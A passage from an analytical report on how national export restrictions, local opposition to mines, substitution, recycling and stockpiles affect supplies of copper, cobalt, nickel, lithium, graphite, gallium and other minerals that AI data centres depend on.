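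By late November, cobalt hydroxide had lost almost half its April value. Prices fell because buyers wanted less and recyclers were supplying more, not because Congo had exported too much. Its exports for the nine months were 15% below a proportional share of the annual quota. On 30 November 2026, Congo suspended exports again. AP's *World's biggest producer Congo suspends export of cobalt critical for rechargeable batteries* (2026) reports that the regulator blamed lower consumption and growing stocks. The regulator will review the ban after four months.

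The government has gained less than the price rise suggests. Compared with the value of its 2024 export volume at the price before the first ban, Congo's reduced exports were worth about 1.7 times as much at the April peak, but only about 0.9 times as much by late November. Congo can still sell the unsold cobalt later, though.

The cobalt restrictions have not reduced copper supply. Companies can sell the copper and store the cobalt. Reuters' *Congo copper exports hit record levels* (2026) reports that copper exports reached a record 1.72 million tonnes in the first half of 2026.

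In June Congo also banned exports of copper concentrate. When the news came out in August, the copper price rose by as much as 1.8% in a morning. But Congo already refines nearly all its copper, according to a Reuters story in the Ghanaian Times, *Congo bans copper, cobalt concentrates exports* (2026). In the first quarter, concentrate made up only 2.6% of the copper it exported as concentrate or refined metal. The government had announced similar bans in 2013, 2019 and 2023, then granted waivers when local smelters could not cope. BMI expects no material effect this time, according to Bulbulia (2026), *No material impact anticipated for copper, cobalt market from DRC policy shift*.

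### Indonesia's nickel

Indonesia first banned exports of nickel ore in January 2014. The US Geological Survey estimates that Indonesian mines produced about 440,000 tonnes of nickel in 2013 and less than half as much in 2014. The government relaxed the ban in 2017 and restored it in full in January 2020.

By then Chinese companies, led by the steelmaker Tsingshan, were building smelters beside the ore. In 2024 Indonesia mined about 2.2 million tonnes of nickel, five times as much as in 2013 and around 60% of the world total. The extra metal pushed down the world price and forced mines in Australia and New Caledonia to close. Few countries can match Indonesia's very large share of the world's ore, its cheap coal for power, and its Chinese partners, who knew how to process low-grade ore at low cost.

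Indonesia's government now wants higher prices, and has turned from bringing refineries into the country to limiting mining. It approved 379 million tonnes of nickel ore for 2025, and the miners' association expected 260 to 270 million for 2026 (Reuters, *Indonesian nickel miner group says 2026 production quota additions to be granted*, 2026). The limits have been hard to maintain. In June the government relaxed the quotas and dropped a plan to take a share of mining profits (Karyza, *Govt scraps mining profit-sharing plan, relaxes coal and nickel quotas*, 2026). By October the ministry put the revised quota at about 290 million tonnes (东方财富网, *印尼政府已批准修订后的2026年RKAB镍矿生产配额约为2.9亿吨*, 2026).

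In December the miners' association gave a much higher figure, 372 million tonnes, for the quotas approved so far. The ministry and the association may be counting different things, but actual production is a better guide than either number. 东方财富网's *APNI：2026年印尼镍矿获批配额高达3.72亿湿吨 2027年RKAB或进一步收紧* (2026) reports that miners produced at most 230 million tonnes from January to October, compared with about 320 million in all of 2025. At that rate, output in 2026 will be about 14% lower. Indonesia, the world's largest nickel producer, is also importing 22 to 25 million tonnes of ore this year.

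The ministry plans a 2027 nickel ore quota of 225 to 250 million tonnes, according to Shangbao Indonesia's *印尼拟将2027年镍矿石产量配额 降至2.25亿—2.5亿吨* (2026). If officials enforce it, output will fall by another 9 to 18%.

### Zimbabwe and Mozambique

Zimbabwe banned exports of raw lithium ore in December 2022 but still let companies export concentrate. It now wants them to process the concentrate into lithium sulphate, which is closer to battery material, before exporting it. It suspended concentrate exports in February 2026 and allowed them again in April under company quotas. A complete ban on concentrate exports is due on 1 January 2027. Until then companies pay a 10% export tax, according to The Zimbabwean's *Zimbabwe lithium concentrate ban takes effect in January* (2026).

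Only the Chinese-owned Prospect Lithium Zimbabwe has finished a sulphate plant. The $400 million plant has been fully running since May, according to eNCA's *As Zimbabwe's raw lithium ban pays off, ambitions grow* (2026). Xinhua's *Zimbabwe insists on 2027 lithium concentrates export ban deadline* (2026) reports that the finance minister suggested companies without a plant pay Prospect or another producer, Bikita Minerals, to process their concentrate. But Bikita's plant will not open until July 2027. In November, the government still refused to move the January 2027 deadline, according to The Zimbabwe Mail's *Zimbabwe Maintains January 2027 Lithium Export Ban* (2026).

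The restrictions have not yet reduced total exports over the year. SMM's *Zimbabwe's lithium landscape* reports that sales of spodumene concentrate, the main kind, reached $1.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, while the average price rose from $387 to $1,483 a tonne. Dividing sales by price gives about 1.22 million tonnes, up about 22% from 1 million a year earlier. Exports grew despite the suspension, perhaps because companies were hurrying to sell before the ban.

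Zimbabwe mined about 9% of the world's lithium in 2024. If it holds back all its concentrate in the first half of 2027, until the plant at the Bikita mine opens, it will delay roughly 4% of a year's world supply.

Mozambique is the world's third-largest producer of graphite, according to *Mozambique tightens grip on mining with 15% state stake rule, local processing* (2026). Lithium-ion batteries use graphite in the anode, the electrode that holds the lithium when the battery is charged. In June 2026 the president signed a law that gives the state a free 15% share of every mining project and bans exports of unprocessed and semi-processed minerals. Ministers can grant exemptions from the export ban, according to Addamah's *Mozambique Enacts Mining Sovereignty Law, Mandating State Equity and Local Processing* (2026).

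In October, Mozambique's president said the state's share in mines could rise to 20%, and the government plans $4.2 billion of processing plants (The Rio Times, *Mozambique State Stake in Mines Eyes 20%*, 2026). A new Chinese-built plant can already refine some of the country's graphite (Ncube, *Mozambique Starts Refining Its Own Graphite for Batteries*, 2026). An industry executive warned that the state's free stake could deter foreign investors (Reuters, *Mozambique's new mine ownership rules could deter foreign investment, industry body says*, 2026), but it is too early to measure any effect on output.

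So far, local protest has had a clearer effect on Mozambique's graphite. Farmers with grievances over resettlement began blocking Balama, the country's largest graphite mine, in September 2024. Its Australian owner, Syrah Resources, could not resume production until June 2025.

### Chile and Mexico

Chile has treated lithium as a strategic mineral since 1979 and lets companies extract it only under contract with the state. In April 2023 President Gabriel Boric announced that the state would take majority control of new projects in the most important salt flats. The first large result was Codelco's partnership with SQM in the Atacama, which took effect in December 2025 and runs until 2060. Codelco has a majority by one share and gets most of the profits from the additional output, while SQM contributes its plants and experience.

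President José Antonio Kast, who favours private investment, took over from Boric in March 2026. The partnership's contracts bind his government too.

Mexico nationalised its lithium in April 2022 and set up a state company, LitioMx, to develop it. In 2023 the government cancelled the concessions of China's Ganfeng Lithium in Sonora, where the company had planned to produce up to 35,000 tonnes of lithium carbonate a year, about 2.7% of world production in 2024. Ganfeng took the dispute to international arbitration. LitioMx has little money and no experience of extracting lithium from clay, which almost no company has done on a commercial scale. Mexico still has no commercial lithium mine, although Ganfeng might have struggled with the clay as well.

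### Do restrictions reduce world supply?

| Country and mineral | Main restrictions | Effect on output or exports |
|---|---|---|
| Congo, cobalt | Export bans in 2025 and 2026, with quotas in between | Exports down 58% from 2024 to 2026 |
| Indonesia, nickel | Ore export ban in 2014 and 2020 | Mine output five times higher by 2024 |
| Indonesia, nickel | Lower mining quotas in 2026 | Ore output down about 14% |
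| Zimbabwe, lithium | Concentrate quotas in 2026, ban due in 2027 | Exports of spodumene concentrate up about 22% |
| Mozambique, graphite | Ban on unprocessed exports in 2026 | Too early to measure |
| Chile, lithium | State majority in new partnerships | Expansion planned |
| Mexico, lithium | Nationalisation in 2022 | No commercial production |

The effect of a restriction depends largely on the government's aim. Congo and, since 2026, Indonesia have held back metal to raise its price. Indonesia's export ban was instead meant to attract smelters, and the country ended up producing far more nickel than before. But that increase took years, and the ban reduced supply in the meantime.

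Other countries may find it hard to copy Indonesia. According to the IEA, building a refinery costs 20% to over 150% more outside the dominant supplying country, and running one costs about 50% more. A government with a small share of the world's ore cannot make companies pay the extra cost, because the companies can mine elsewhere.

### When a local dispute becomes national policy

Governments imposed these restrictions to get more money and jobs from mining, not in response to campaigns against mines. President Emmerson Mnangagwa of Zimbabwe said he would "rather leave our valuable minerals underground" than export them unprocessed. Local protest has changed national policy elsewhere, usually when people far from the mine also had something to lose.

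El Salvador is the clearest case. In the 2000s a Canadian company, Pacific Rim, wanted to open a gold mine in Cabañas province. Residents feared for their water, and so did people in the capital, because the site was in the basin of the Lempa River, which supplies much of the country. Gunmen killed several opponents of the mine in 2009. The Catholic Church supported the opponents, and in March 2017 El Salvador became the first country to ban all metal mining. The government lost little from the ban, since the country had no large metal mine in operation.

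Peru's government has much more to lose from restricting mining, because minerals earn over half of the country's export income. In 2011 and 2012, protesters in Cajamarca, also worried about water, forced Newmont to suspend Conga, a $4.8 billion gold and copper project, but the government did not stop mining elsewhere.

Elections can turn a local issue into a national one, as they did in Greenland and Serbia. A contract that needs approval from the national parliament can do the same, because it gives protesters across the country a single decision to oppose. In November 2023, two weeks after approving the Cobre Panamá contract, Panama's legislature passed a moratorium on new metal mining concessions.

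If people mainly object to how little the country earns from a mine, a government can often satisfy them by negotiating better terms, though this does less for farmers who fear losing their water. Many Mongolians thought they were getting too little from Oyu Tolgoi, a huge copper mine in the Gobi desert. In January 2022 Rio Tinto wrote off $2.4 billion that the government owed the project, and the two sides agreed to start mining underground.

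Governments also change national policy to overcome local opposition. El Salvador's legislature repealed the mining ban in December 2024 at President Nayib Bukele's request, over the Church's objections. The European Union's Critical Raw Materials Act of 2024 requires authorities to decide within 27 months on permits for mines designated as strategic. Under a 2020 law in Indonesia, people who obstruct a licensed mine can be jailed for up to a year.

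Indonesia's nickel boom depended partly on the government's willingness to let mining spread across islands where many villagers opposed it. The government has backed down where a protest attracted national attention. In June 2025, after a campaign by environmental groups, it revoked four nickel licences in Raja Ampat, an archipelago famous for its coral reefs, though those licences accounted for little of the country's nickel output.

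### Which of these minerals AI needs

Cobalt has the most dramatic price history of these minerals but matters little to AI. Chipmakers line some of the finest copper wiring in processors with cobalt films a few nanometres thick. Ten films, each two nanometres thick, would add up to about 13 milligrams of cobalt on a standard 300-millimetre wafer, or about 13 kilograms for a million wafers. Even if manufacturing waste made the amount used many times larger, it would still be a negligible share of the world's supply. Some lithium-ion batteries contain more cobalt, but most storage batteries use lithium iron phosphate cells, which contain none.

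Those cells contain no nickel either. Indonesia's nickel goes mainly into stainless steel, which data centres can buy from many suppliers.

Graphite is harder to avoid, because lithium iron phosphate batteries need it as well. Graphite can store at most 372 ampere-hours per kilogram, so a 3.2-volt battery needs at least 0.84 kilograms per kilowatt-hour. The two gigawatt-hours of batteries at a one-gigawatt site would contain about 2,000 tonnes, allowing for some loss. That is roughly 0.1% of the graphite mined worldwide each year. Battery makers also use synthetic graphite made from oil and coal products. China refines over 90% of the world's graphite, so its decisions matter far more than Mozambique's.

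Those batteries also need lithium, but Zimbabwe's ban is unlikely to stop data centres from getting them, because data centres can outbid carmakers and grid operators for the rest of the world's supply. Holding back Zimbabwe's concentrate for half a year would still delay about 50,000 tonnes of lithium carbonate, more than the 24,000 to 30,000 tonnes in all the batteries that data centres are likely to have by 2030.

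A government could harm AI most by restricting copper. In the first half of 2026, Congo exported copper at a rate of 3.4 million tonnes a year, or 12% of what the world uses. If it cut those exports by 58%, as it did with cobalt, world supply would fall by about 2 million tonnes a year, almost four times the amount that local opposition holds back.

If every 1% rise in price cut demand by 0.2% and no other mine produced more, losing 2 million tonnes of copper would raise its price by roughly 40%. From September's record price, that would add about $200,000, or 0.4%, to the cost of a megawatt of AI capacity. If every buyer's supply instead fell by the same percentage, data centres would get 7% less copper. Even this extreme case falls short of the 10% threshold, though an equally severe restriction in Chile, the largest producer, might cross it.

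### Could producers act together?

Oil exporters raised prices in the 1970s by selling less oil, and copper exporters tried to do the same. Chile, Peru, Zambia and Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, had formed a group called CIPEC in 1967, and they agreed to cut copper exports by 10% in late 1974 and by 15% the next year. But a recession held the price down, other countries kept producing, and Chile later chose to expand its production. The group dissolved in 1988. Jamaica sharply raised its tax on bauxite in 1974 and collected much more revenue at first, but aluminium companies moved their investment to Australia, Guinea and Brazil.

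A simple calculation helps explain this pattern. Suppose each 1% rise in price cuts world demand by 0.2% and raises other producers' output by 0.2%. Both changes reduce the sales of the group pushing the price up. If the group's market share is s, its sales fall by (0.2 + 0.2 × (1 − s)) / s per cent for each 1% rise in price. The group earns more by selling less as long as this fall is below 1%.

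| Producers | Share of world mine output | Sales lost per 1% price rise | If others respond twice as strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congo, cobalt | 75% | 0.33% | 0.67% |
| Indonesia, nickel | 60% | 0.47% | 0.93% |
| Chile, Peru and Congo, copper | 49% | 0.62% | 1.23% |
| Chile and Argentina, lithium | 28% | 1.23% | 2.46% |
| Congo alone, copper | 14% | 2.66% | 5.31% |

The elasticities are illustrative, but the results fit what governments have done. Congo restricts cobalt, a market it dominates, and sells as much copper as it can. Indonesia can gain from limiting nickel supply on its own, but the gain nearly disappears once buyers and rivals have had time to respond. A Latin American lithium cartel, which politicians there have discussed for years, would lose money from the start unless Australia, the largest producer, joined.

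A copper cartel of Chile, Peru and Congo could profit for a year or two. By the same calculation, cutting its sales by 10% would raise the copper price by about 16% and the cost of AI capacity by less than 0.2%. The three governments would also have to impose the cuts on the foreign companies that own many of the mines, and each could earn more by quietly letting its own mines produce while the others held back. Indonesia, the second-largest cobalt producer, is in a similar position with that metal, and MiningMX expects that it could benefit from Congo's new ban.

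## How fast substitution, recycling and stockpiles can fill a gap

When a mine closes or a government stops exports, buyers can switch to another material, redesign products to use less, recover more scrap, draw on stocks or find a new producer. How much time they have depends on the cause of the loss. A lawsuit against an unbuilt copper mine gives cable makers years to adapt, but China's 2024 ban on gallium exports to the United States took effect at once.

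Substitution in other industries can also free up minerals for AI companies. If a maker of air conditioners switches from copper to aluminium, the copper it no longer buys can go into a data centre.

### Aluminium in place of copper

Aluminium costs about a quarter as much per tonne as copper, according to Reuters' *Why companies are swapping copper for aluminium*. It conducts less well, so an aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-section to carry the same current. But copper is 3.3 times as dense, so the aluminium cable weighs half as much, and the metal in it costs about an eighth as much.

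Many buyers still choose copper. Aluminium cables are thicker, so they need bigger ducts and enclosures, their joints need more care, and factories have to retool. Manufacturers usually start to consider switching when copper costs 3.5 to 4 times as much as aluminium. The ratio reached a record 4.3 in January 2026 and was still about 4.2 in June, but the switch has been slow. Prysmian, the world's largest cable maker, uses about 40% aluminium by weight, only three percentage points more than five years ago. Wood Mackenzie's *Copper substitution* argues that the market overestimates both the speed and the scale of the change, because manufacturers pay more attention to how much money they would save after redesign costs than to the price ratio.

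Some of the easiest substitution of aluminium for copper has already happened. According to the Chinese metals data firm Mysteel, aluminium makes up over 90% of new high-voltage overhead lines. Mysteel sees more room for substitution in low-voltage networks, where aluminium alloy cables made up 45% of purchases by China's State Grid in 2025. It considers copper indispensable at medium voltage, but many American utilities bury aluminium cables at those voltages.

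Transformers can also have aluminium windings, and many small ones do. Aluminium-wound transformers are bulkier for the same power, and makers of the largest units mostly use copper, which is stronger and helps the windings survive a short circuit.

Yergin and colleagues expect power lines to use up to 7.1 million tonnes of copper a year by 2040. If aluminium replaced another tenth of that, it would free about 700,000 tonnes, more than the 550,000 that local opposition now keeps off the market. At the pace of Prysmian's customers, that shift would take about seven years.

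Aluminium has supply problems of its own. The Middle East makes around 8% of the world's aluminium, and the IEA reports that several smelters there cut output during the 2026 conflict. The United States has a 50% tariff on aluminium imports. S&P Global's *North American aluminum leaders eyeing substitution trends amid record prices* (2026) describes an industry meeting where American executives worried that their own customers would switch to steel or plastic.

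### Less copper inside the data centre

Yergin and colleagues call the options for replacing copper in data centres "minimal" and report that copper is considered "non-negotiable" in dense AI halls. They expect only one shift, to optical fibre between racks, which would save 4 to 5 tonnes of copper per megawatt, or 10 to 17% of the total.

They are largely right about the densest server rooms, which have little space for thicker aluminium cables. Elsewhere on the site, aluminium is becoming more common. Egest Balla, who analyses cable markets at the consultancy CRU, told Tom's Hardware that small and medium-sized operators were starting to consider it. Recycling Today's *Rio Tinto, Prysmian partner on low-carbon aluminum solutions for data centers* reports that Rio Tinto, one of the copper study's sponsors, has partnered with Prysmian and made aluminium for trial data-centre cables. CRU expects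 aluminium's share to rise even in server rooms.

The study gives too little weight to thrifting, especially through 800-volt power. Nvidia claims that distributing power around the building as 800-volt direct current takes 45% less copper than the usual 415-volt alternating current. The figure follows from its estimate that the same conductor can carry 85% more power, so the same load needs only 1/1.85, or 54%, of the copper. But Nvidia is promoting the new system, and reviews such as *Emerging Vertical Power Delivery in AI Data Centers* (2026) repeat the 45% figure without testing it.

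A better test is *Comparative Analysis of 400 V AC and Bipolar 800 V DC*, a master's thesis at the Polytechnic University of Milan. Rahmatijami Mahmoudabadi designed the cabling of a 9.6-megawatt site both ways, with the same routes, loads and spare circuits. She sized the direct-current cables by two methods. The first used the thinnest cables that would neither overheat nor lose too much voltage. The second, more cautious method kept the current per square millimetre no higher than in the existing cables. The tonnages below are her volumes multiplied by the density of copper.

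| Cabling of a 9.6-megawatt site | Copper, cubic metres | Copper, tonnes | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400-volt alternating current | 51.55 | 462 | – |
| 800-volt direct current, cautious sizing | 40.19 | 360 | 22% |
| 800-volt direct current, thinnest cables | 27.01 | 242 | 48% |

Nvidia's 45% is therefore plausible, but only near the top of the range. The percentages are more useful than the tonnages because this site has an unusually large amount of cable. Its existing cables alone contain 48 tonnes of copper per megawatt, more than S&P Global estimates most data centres contain in total.

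There is no consistent breakdown of where the copper in an AI data centre goes. If half of a typical 35 tonnes per megawatt is in the building's power distribution, the new voltage would save 4 to 8 tonnes per megawatt. Using fibre as well would raise the saving to 8 to 13 tonnes, or roughly a quarter to a third of the total. Developers could then build as much data centre capacity even if their copper supply fell by 10%.

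The busbars in the racks of a one-gigawatt data centre could need 200 tonnes of copper, according to a corrected Nvidia article. The article originally said "half a million tons", possibly a mistake for half a million pounds. The corrected figure is 0.2 tonnes per megawatt, less than 1% of the data centre's copper, so almost all of the saving has to come from the rest of the building.

That will delay the saving, because Nvidia is starting at the rack. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Moves 800-VDC Power Architecture From Concept to Production* describes three stages. The first, due in the third quarter of 2026, is a cabinet beside the servers that converts the building's alternating current to 800 volts. Nvidia's *Why Scaling AI Compute Performance Requires a New Power Architecture* presents this as an advantage because owners need not rewire existing buildings, but it also leaves the copper in those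 buildings in place. The second stage, in late 2027, supplies whole rows of racks, and the third, in 2029, a whole hall.

TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s 800V Power Rack to Debut as an Optional Configuration* (2026) forecasts widespread use of the 800-volt power racks in 2028. Balla, in *Higher voltage, less copper*, expects wider adoption of 800-volt distribution only from the early 2030s. One difficulty is safety. Alternating current drops to zero 100 or 120 times a second, which helps a circuit breaker put out the arc that forms as it opens. Direct current needs different breakers because it lacks these zero points, and engineers are still settling the rules for grounding and protection. *Toward Next-Generation AI Data Centers* (2026) describes alternating current as still the dominant choice.

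Fibre also has limits as a substitute for copper. The market research firm IDTechEx describes Nvidia as "copper-first" for links within the rack, where distances are short. A newer design, co-packaged optics, puts the optical parts in the same package as the switch chip. I-Connect007 reports a TrendForce forecast that it could reach 35% of optical modules in AI data centres by 2030. Each of these optical links needs a laser, and the indium phosphide used to make lasers is already harder to get than copper.

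Forecasters disagree about how much all this will save. Balla estimates in *CRU expands long term data centre metallics forecasting* that data centres will use about 1.5 million tonnes of copper and aluminium combined in 2030. The total would be 1.1 million tonnes if operators build less and save more metal than expected, or 1.9 million if they build more and save less. Wood Mackenzie expects metal use inside data centres to grow by 8 to 10% a year into the early 2030s and then shrink by 2 to 3% a year. But higher voltage in the server hall does not reduce the metal needed outside it, and Wood Mackenzie estimates that the whole power system needs three to four times as much metal as the data centre itself, according to The Northern Miner's *The metals AI data centres need most aren’t inside them*.

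### Magnets and converters

Data centres can reduce their use of dysprosium and terbium more easily than carmakers can. These elements help magnets withstand heat, and a cooling fan's motor runs much cooler than a car's. Some pumps and fans can use induction motors, which have no permanent magnets but are somewhat larger and less efficient. Solid-state drives also have no magnets, but they cost more than hard drives for the same storage.

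Magnet makers can also coat a finished magnet with a heavy rare earth such as dysprosium and heat it, so that the metal spreads along the boundaries between the crystals, where it is most effective. This process, called grain boundary diffusion, uses much less dysprosium than mixing it through the whole magnet. The IEA finds only one supplier of the equipment outside China, and its equipment reportedly costs more than ten times as much as the Chinese equivalent.

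Power converters can use silicon carbide in place of gallium nitride, especially at higher voltages. Ordinary silicon also works, but the converter is larger and wastes more power. Either way, engineers have to redesign and retest the product, which commonly takes a year or more, so a factory that runs out of gallium next month can't rely on either substitute.

### Why recycling is slow

The IEA expects average recycling rates for the main energy minerals to rise from around 10% today to nearly 20% by 2040. For copper, Yergin and colleagues estimate that recyclers already recover half of the metal in discarded products and could recover 66% by 2040. That would yield 10.4 million tonnes a year, which is a quarter of the demand they forecast and about a third of the smaller supply they expect.

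Recycling can't supply much more than that because most copper is still in use. Buildings, power lines, vehicles and machines contain over 450 million tonnes of it, and owners don't tear out working cables when the price rises. The copper that reaches scrapyards this year went into products decades ago, when the world used much less of it.

Suppose copper stays in use for 30 years and demand grows by 2.7% a year, as in S&P Global's forecast. The products scrapped in a given year would then contain 1/1.027³⁰, or 45%, as much copper as the world needs that year. Recovering 66% of that copper would meet 30% of demand. Even if all of it were recovered, mines would still have to supply the other 55%.

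Better collection would still help. S&P Global's figures imply that products discarded in 2040 will contain nearly 16 million tonnes of copper. Recovering 66% of it instead of 50% would add about 2.5 million tonnes a year, more than four times what opponents of mines now hold back. But that improvement would take 15 years. In the short run, high prices mainly bring out scrap that dealers have been storing. Factories also sell their offcuts, but these only return metal they have already bought.

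Recyclers might recover copper from data centres sooner than from apartment blocks, because operators replace servers every few years. But most AI sites are too new to supply much scrap copper by 2030, and the cables in their walls will stay in place much longer than the servers.

The minor metals are harder to recover. A discarded phone or server contains very little gallium, so recyclers get it mainly from the waste of wafer factories. FP Analytics estimates that present recycling capacity could meet only about 30% of future germanium demand. Hard drives contain rare earth magnets, but many data centres shred old drives to destroy the data, which scatters the magnets among other scrap. Battery recycling would still leave buyers dependent on China, which has 90% of the world's capacity to recover battery materials, according to the IEA.

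### Public stockpiles

A stockpile can fill a gap faster than any other remedy if the metal is in a form that factories can use. The IEA estimates that stockpiling 11 high-risk materials for countries other than the dominant supplier would have a net cost of under $900 million a year. That amount would buy about 18 megawatts of AI capacity, including chips.

In February 2026 President Trump announced Project Vault, an American reserve funded by a $10 billion loan from the government's Export-Import Bank and nearly $2 billion of private money. Manufacturers commit to buying the materials they need and pay the cost of holding them. Japan has kept state reserves of rare metals since 1983. Its usual target is 60 days of national consumption, with 180 days for some of the riskiest metals. South Korea has been working towards 100 days.

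A sixty-day stockpile is enough to cover a late shipment but can be too small for an export dispute. AXT, which makes indium phosphide wafers, waited about four months for its first Chinese export permits in 2025. A reserve of indium would not have helped its customers, who needed finished wafers. The IEA examined the need to store materials in several forms, among other issues, for its stockpiling framework, which is described in its *2025 was the year when the risks of highly concentrated critical minerals*.

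Governments can also cause a shortage by all buying at once. CETEx, a research centre at the London School of Economics, calculated that if the announced programmes bought 180 days of net imports, the purchases would exceed 10% of a year's world supply for every product it examined except nickel.

### A reserve of gallium and a reserve of copper

The IEA estimates that data centres will need about 93 tonnes of gallium in 2030, so a two-year reserve at that rate would hold 186 tonnes. The reserve would cost $108 million at the average American import price for 2025, $580 a kilogram. At five times that price, it would cost $540 million, about 1% of the cost of a one-gigawatt AI site. The metal would occupy 32 cubic metres, roughly the volume of a small shipping container. Gallium melts at 30°C, so it would need a cool warehouse or sealed bottles.

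Obtaining the metal would be harder than paying for it. The reserve equals a fifth of the world's 2025 output, nearly all of which came from China. Producers there have enough idle equipment to make 186 tonnes in a few months, but China's commerce ministry would have to license the exports, which would weaken its bargaining position. Purchases spread over five years would add only about 4% to annual demand and attract less attention.

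A two-year stockpile of copper for data centres would weigh just over a million tonnes, based on the IEA's estimate for 2030. At September's record price it would cost $15 billion, 140 times as much as the gallium and more than Project Vault's budget. Interest at 5% would be about $760 million a year, nearly as much as the IEA's estimate for all 11 high-risk materials.

A government that each year bought a surplus as large as the one forecast for 2027 would need almost three years to stockpile a million tonnes of copper. In a shortage, it would have to reserve the copper for data centres, because the stock would last only 13 days if it were sold to everyone. China made a smaller sale of this kind in 2021 to restrain prices, selling 110,000 tonnes from its state reserves, or about three days of its own consumption.

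A reserve also has to last until new supply arrives. New gallium equipment takes two or three years to build, so a two-year reserve covers most of the wait, but a new copper mine takes 17 years on average. A copper reserve could therefore cover a strike or a mudslide but could not replace a mine that opponents have permanently stopped.

An individual developer can protect itself much more cheaply by buying copper early. The copper for a one-gigawatt site costs about $517 million at the record price. Buying it two years early would add roughly $52 million in interest, or 0.1% of a $50 billion project. Ordering finished cables early would be wiser than buying raw copper, which a developer can't install.

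### New gallium from old refineries

Alumina refineries and zinc smelters outside China could produce gallium without any new mine by recovering what they now discard. The equipment can be cheap. Korea Zinc's recovery unit at its Onsan smelter, for example, had a budget of about $40 million. Companies have announced the following plans.

| Site | Planned gallium, tonnes a year | Planned start |
|---|---|---|
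| Wagerup, Western Australia (Alcoa) | 100 | 2026 |
| Gramercy, Louisiana (Atalco) | 50 | In development |
| Central Greece (Metlen) | 50 | 2027 |
| Vaudreuil, Quebec (Rio Tinto) | 40 | Demonstration plant first |
| Onsan, South Korea (Korea Zinc) | 15.5 | 2028 |

Together they would produce about 255 tonnes of gallium a year, more than China's net exports of 159 tonnes in 2022. Data centres need about 93 tonnes in 2030, which Wagerup alone could cover. This is the most complete remedy for any mineral that AI uses, and most of the new supply could arrive before 2030.

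The plans may still fail if Chinese producers cut their prices, as they did before plants in Europe and Kazakhstan stopped production in the 2010s. The new plants will also need to purify the metal for electronics, and the IEA warns that only one or two specialised suppliers make the equipment needed to reach ultra-high purity.

The new plants would also give local opposition more influence over gallium supply. Alcoa's refineries in Western Australia run on bauxite from the jarrah forest south of Perth, where many residents oppose further clearing. If the Wagerup refinery became the main source of gallium outside China, supply would depend much more on its bauxite than it does on any one mine's today, and a refinery designed for local ore cannot easily switch to another kind.

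### Neon, quartz and helium

Chipmakers have lost much of their supply of an essential material three times since 2022, twice because of war and once because of a storm. These shocks show whether stocks and substitutes keep factories running when there is no time to build anything.

The first was neon, the main gas in many of the lasers that print circuit patterns on silicon. Two Ukrainian companies, Ingas in Mariupol and Cryoin in Odesa, purified about half of the world's supply for chipmaking. Both stopped production after Russia invaded in February 2022, and prices rose several times over. But chipmakers had been through a smaller shock after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, and many had since built up stocks, found other suppliers or learned to reuse the gas. By autumn 2022, the South Korean memory maker SK Hynix was buying 40% of its neon from domestic suppliers.

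No large chipmaker reported halting production for lack of neon. Worldwide chip sales rose by about 3% in 2022, to a record $574 billion. Sales are an imperfect measure of output. Memory makers did cut production late in the year, but because demand had collapsed.

The quartz shock was shorter. Manufacturers grow silicon crystals from silicon melted in crucibles of extremely pure quartz, most of which comes from mines around Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina. Hurricane Helene flooded the area in September 2024, and both mining companies, Sibelco and The Quartz Corp, stopped work. Sibelco was producing again within about two weeks, and The Quartz Corp some weeks later. Chip output did not visibly fall, because crucible makers and their customers had stocks.

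A two-week interruption is a weak test of how well substitutes and stockpiles can fill a gap. Spruce Pine may be the best example of a mine whose permanent closure could hurt chipmaking, because other deposits and synthetic quartz are more expensive or less proven for this use. People living nearby would have more power over AI than people living near any copper mine. But the mines are old, small and among the town's main employers, and no serious campaign has tried to close them.

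The hardest test was helium, which chipmakers use to control wafer temperature during etching (Scientific American, *The AI boom is dangerously dependent on helium*). Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat* reports that Qatar stopped production at Ras Laffan on 2 March 2026 after Iranian strikes, removing roughly 30% of world supply. Al Majalla's *US-Iran war disrupts the global helium supply chain* puts the loss at 5.2 million cubic metres a month.

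Helium is also difficult to stockpile. Suppliers ship it as a liquid at −269°C, and it slowly boils off, so a container can hold it for only about six weeks. According to Oman Observer's *A helium shortage threatens the chip industry*, about 200 of these containers were stranded in the strait when the war began, and moving and refilling them could take months.

Early reports were alarming. Chan (2026), in *Iran war cut off helium from Qatar*, expected shortages within weeks. *Helium Shipment Disruption Begins Impacting Chip Production* claims in its headline that production was already affected, but the consultant it quotes said only that companies "might start slowing production". However, TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, expected no significant impact. Entrepreneur's *A helium shortage is about to hit the chip industry* points out that chipmakers could also outbid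 other users for the remaining helium, because it is a tiny part of a chip's cost.

In late June, almost four months after the shutdown, TrendForce listed shortages of memory and processors among the constraints on new AI data centres, but did not mention helium. Memory had been scarce since before the war. Expensive helium may have worsened that shortage slightly without anyone measuring the effect, but an effect large enough to delay AI by a year would have been hard to overlook.

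## Whether power, equipment or chips run short first

The shortages AI companies complain about are mainly of memory, processors and electricity. Opponents of mines can slow AI only if minerals become the tightest constraint.

### How a binding constraint works

Suppose that in one year suppliers can provide chips for 20 gigawatts of data centres, transformers for 18 and electricity for 15. They can also provide copper for 40 gigawatts at a price developers will pay. Every site needs all four, so developers can finish only 15 gigawatts. The table shows how that result changes with the supply of each input. All figures are illustrative and in gigawatts.

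| Case | Chips | Transformers | Power | Copper | Capacity built |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 18 | 15 | 40 | 15 |
| A tenth less copper | 20 | 18 | 15 | 36 | 15 |
| A fifth more power | 20 | 18 | 18 | 40 | 18 |
| Three times the chips, transformers and power | 60 | 54 | 45 | 40 | 40 |
| The same, with a tenth less copper | 60 | 54 | 45 | 36 | 36 |

Power limits how much developers can build at first, so losing a tenth of their copper would not reduce construction. At 35 tonnes per megawatt, 15 gigawatts of capacity contains 525,000 tonnes of copper, and developers could lose over 60% of their supply before they had to build less. Copper would become the limit only after the supply of everything else had tripled. After that, losing a tenth of the copper would reduce the capacity they could build by a tenth.

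In practice, money can partly make up for missing power, because a developer who can't get a grid connection may be able to buy gas turbines. The scarcest input also differs from place to place, since chips can go to whichever site is ready but a spare substation in Ohio can't supply a data centre in Virginia.

### Grid connections, transformers and turbines

In 2025 the IEA compared the locations of planned data centres with local grid congestion, rules and connection times, and estimated that grid constraints could delay about 20% of the capacity that developers planned to build by 2030. That is twice the 10% shortfall that would count as material, although some sites may open only a few months late. Connection queues also exaggerate demand, because developers often apply for power in several places and build in one.

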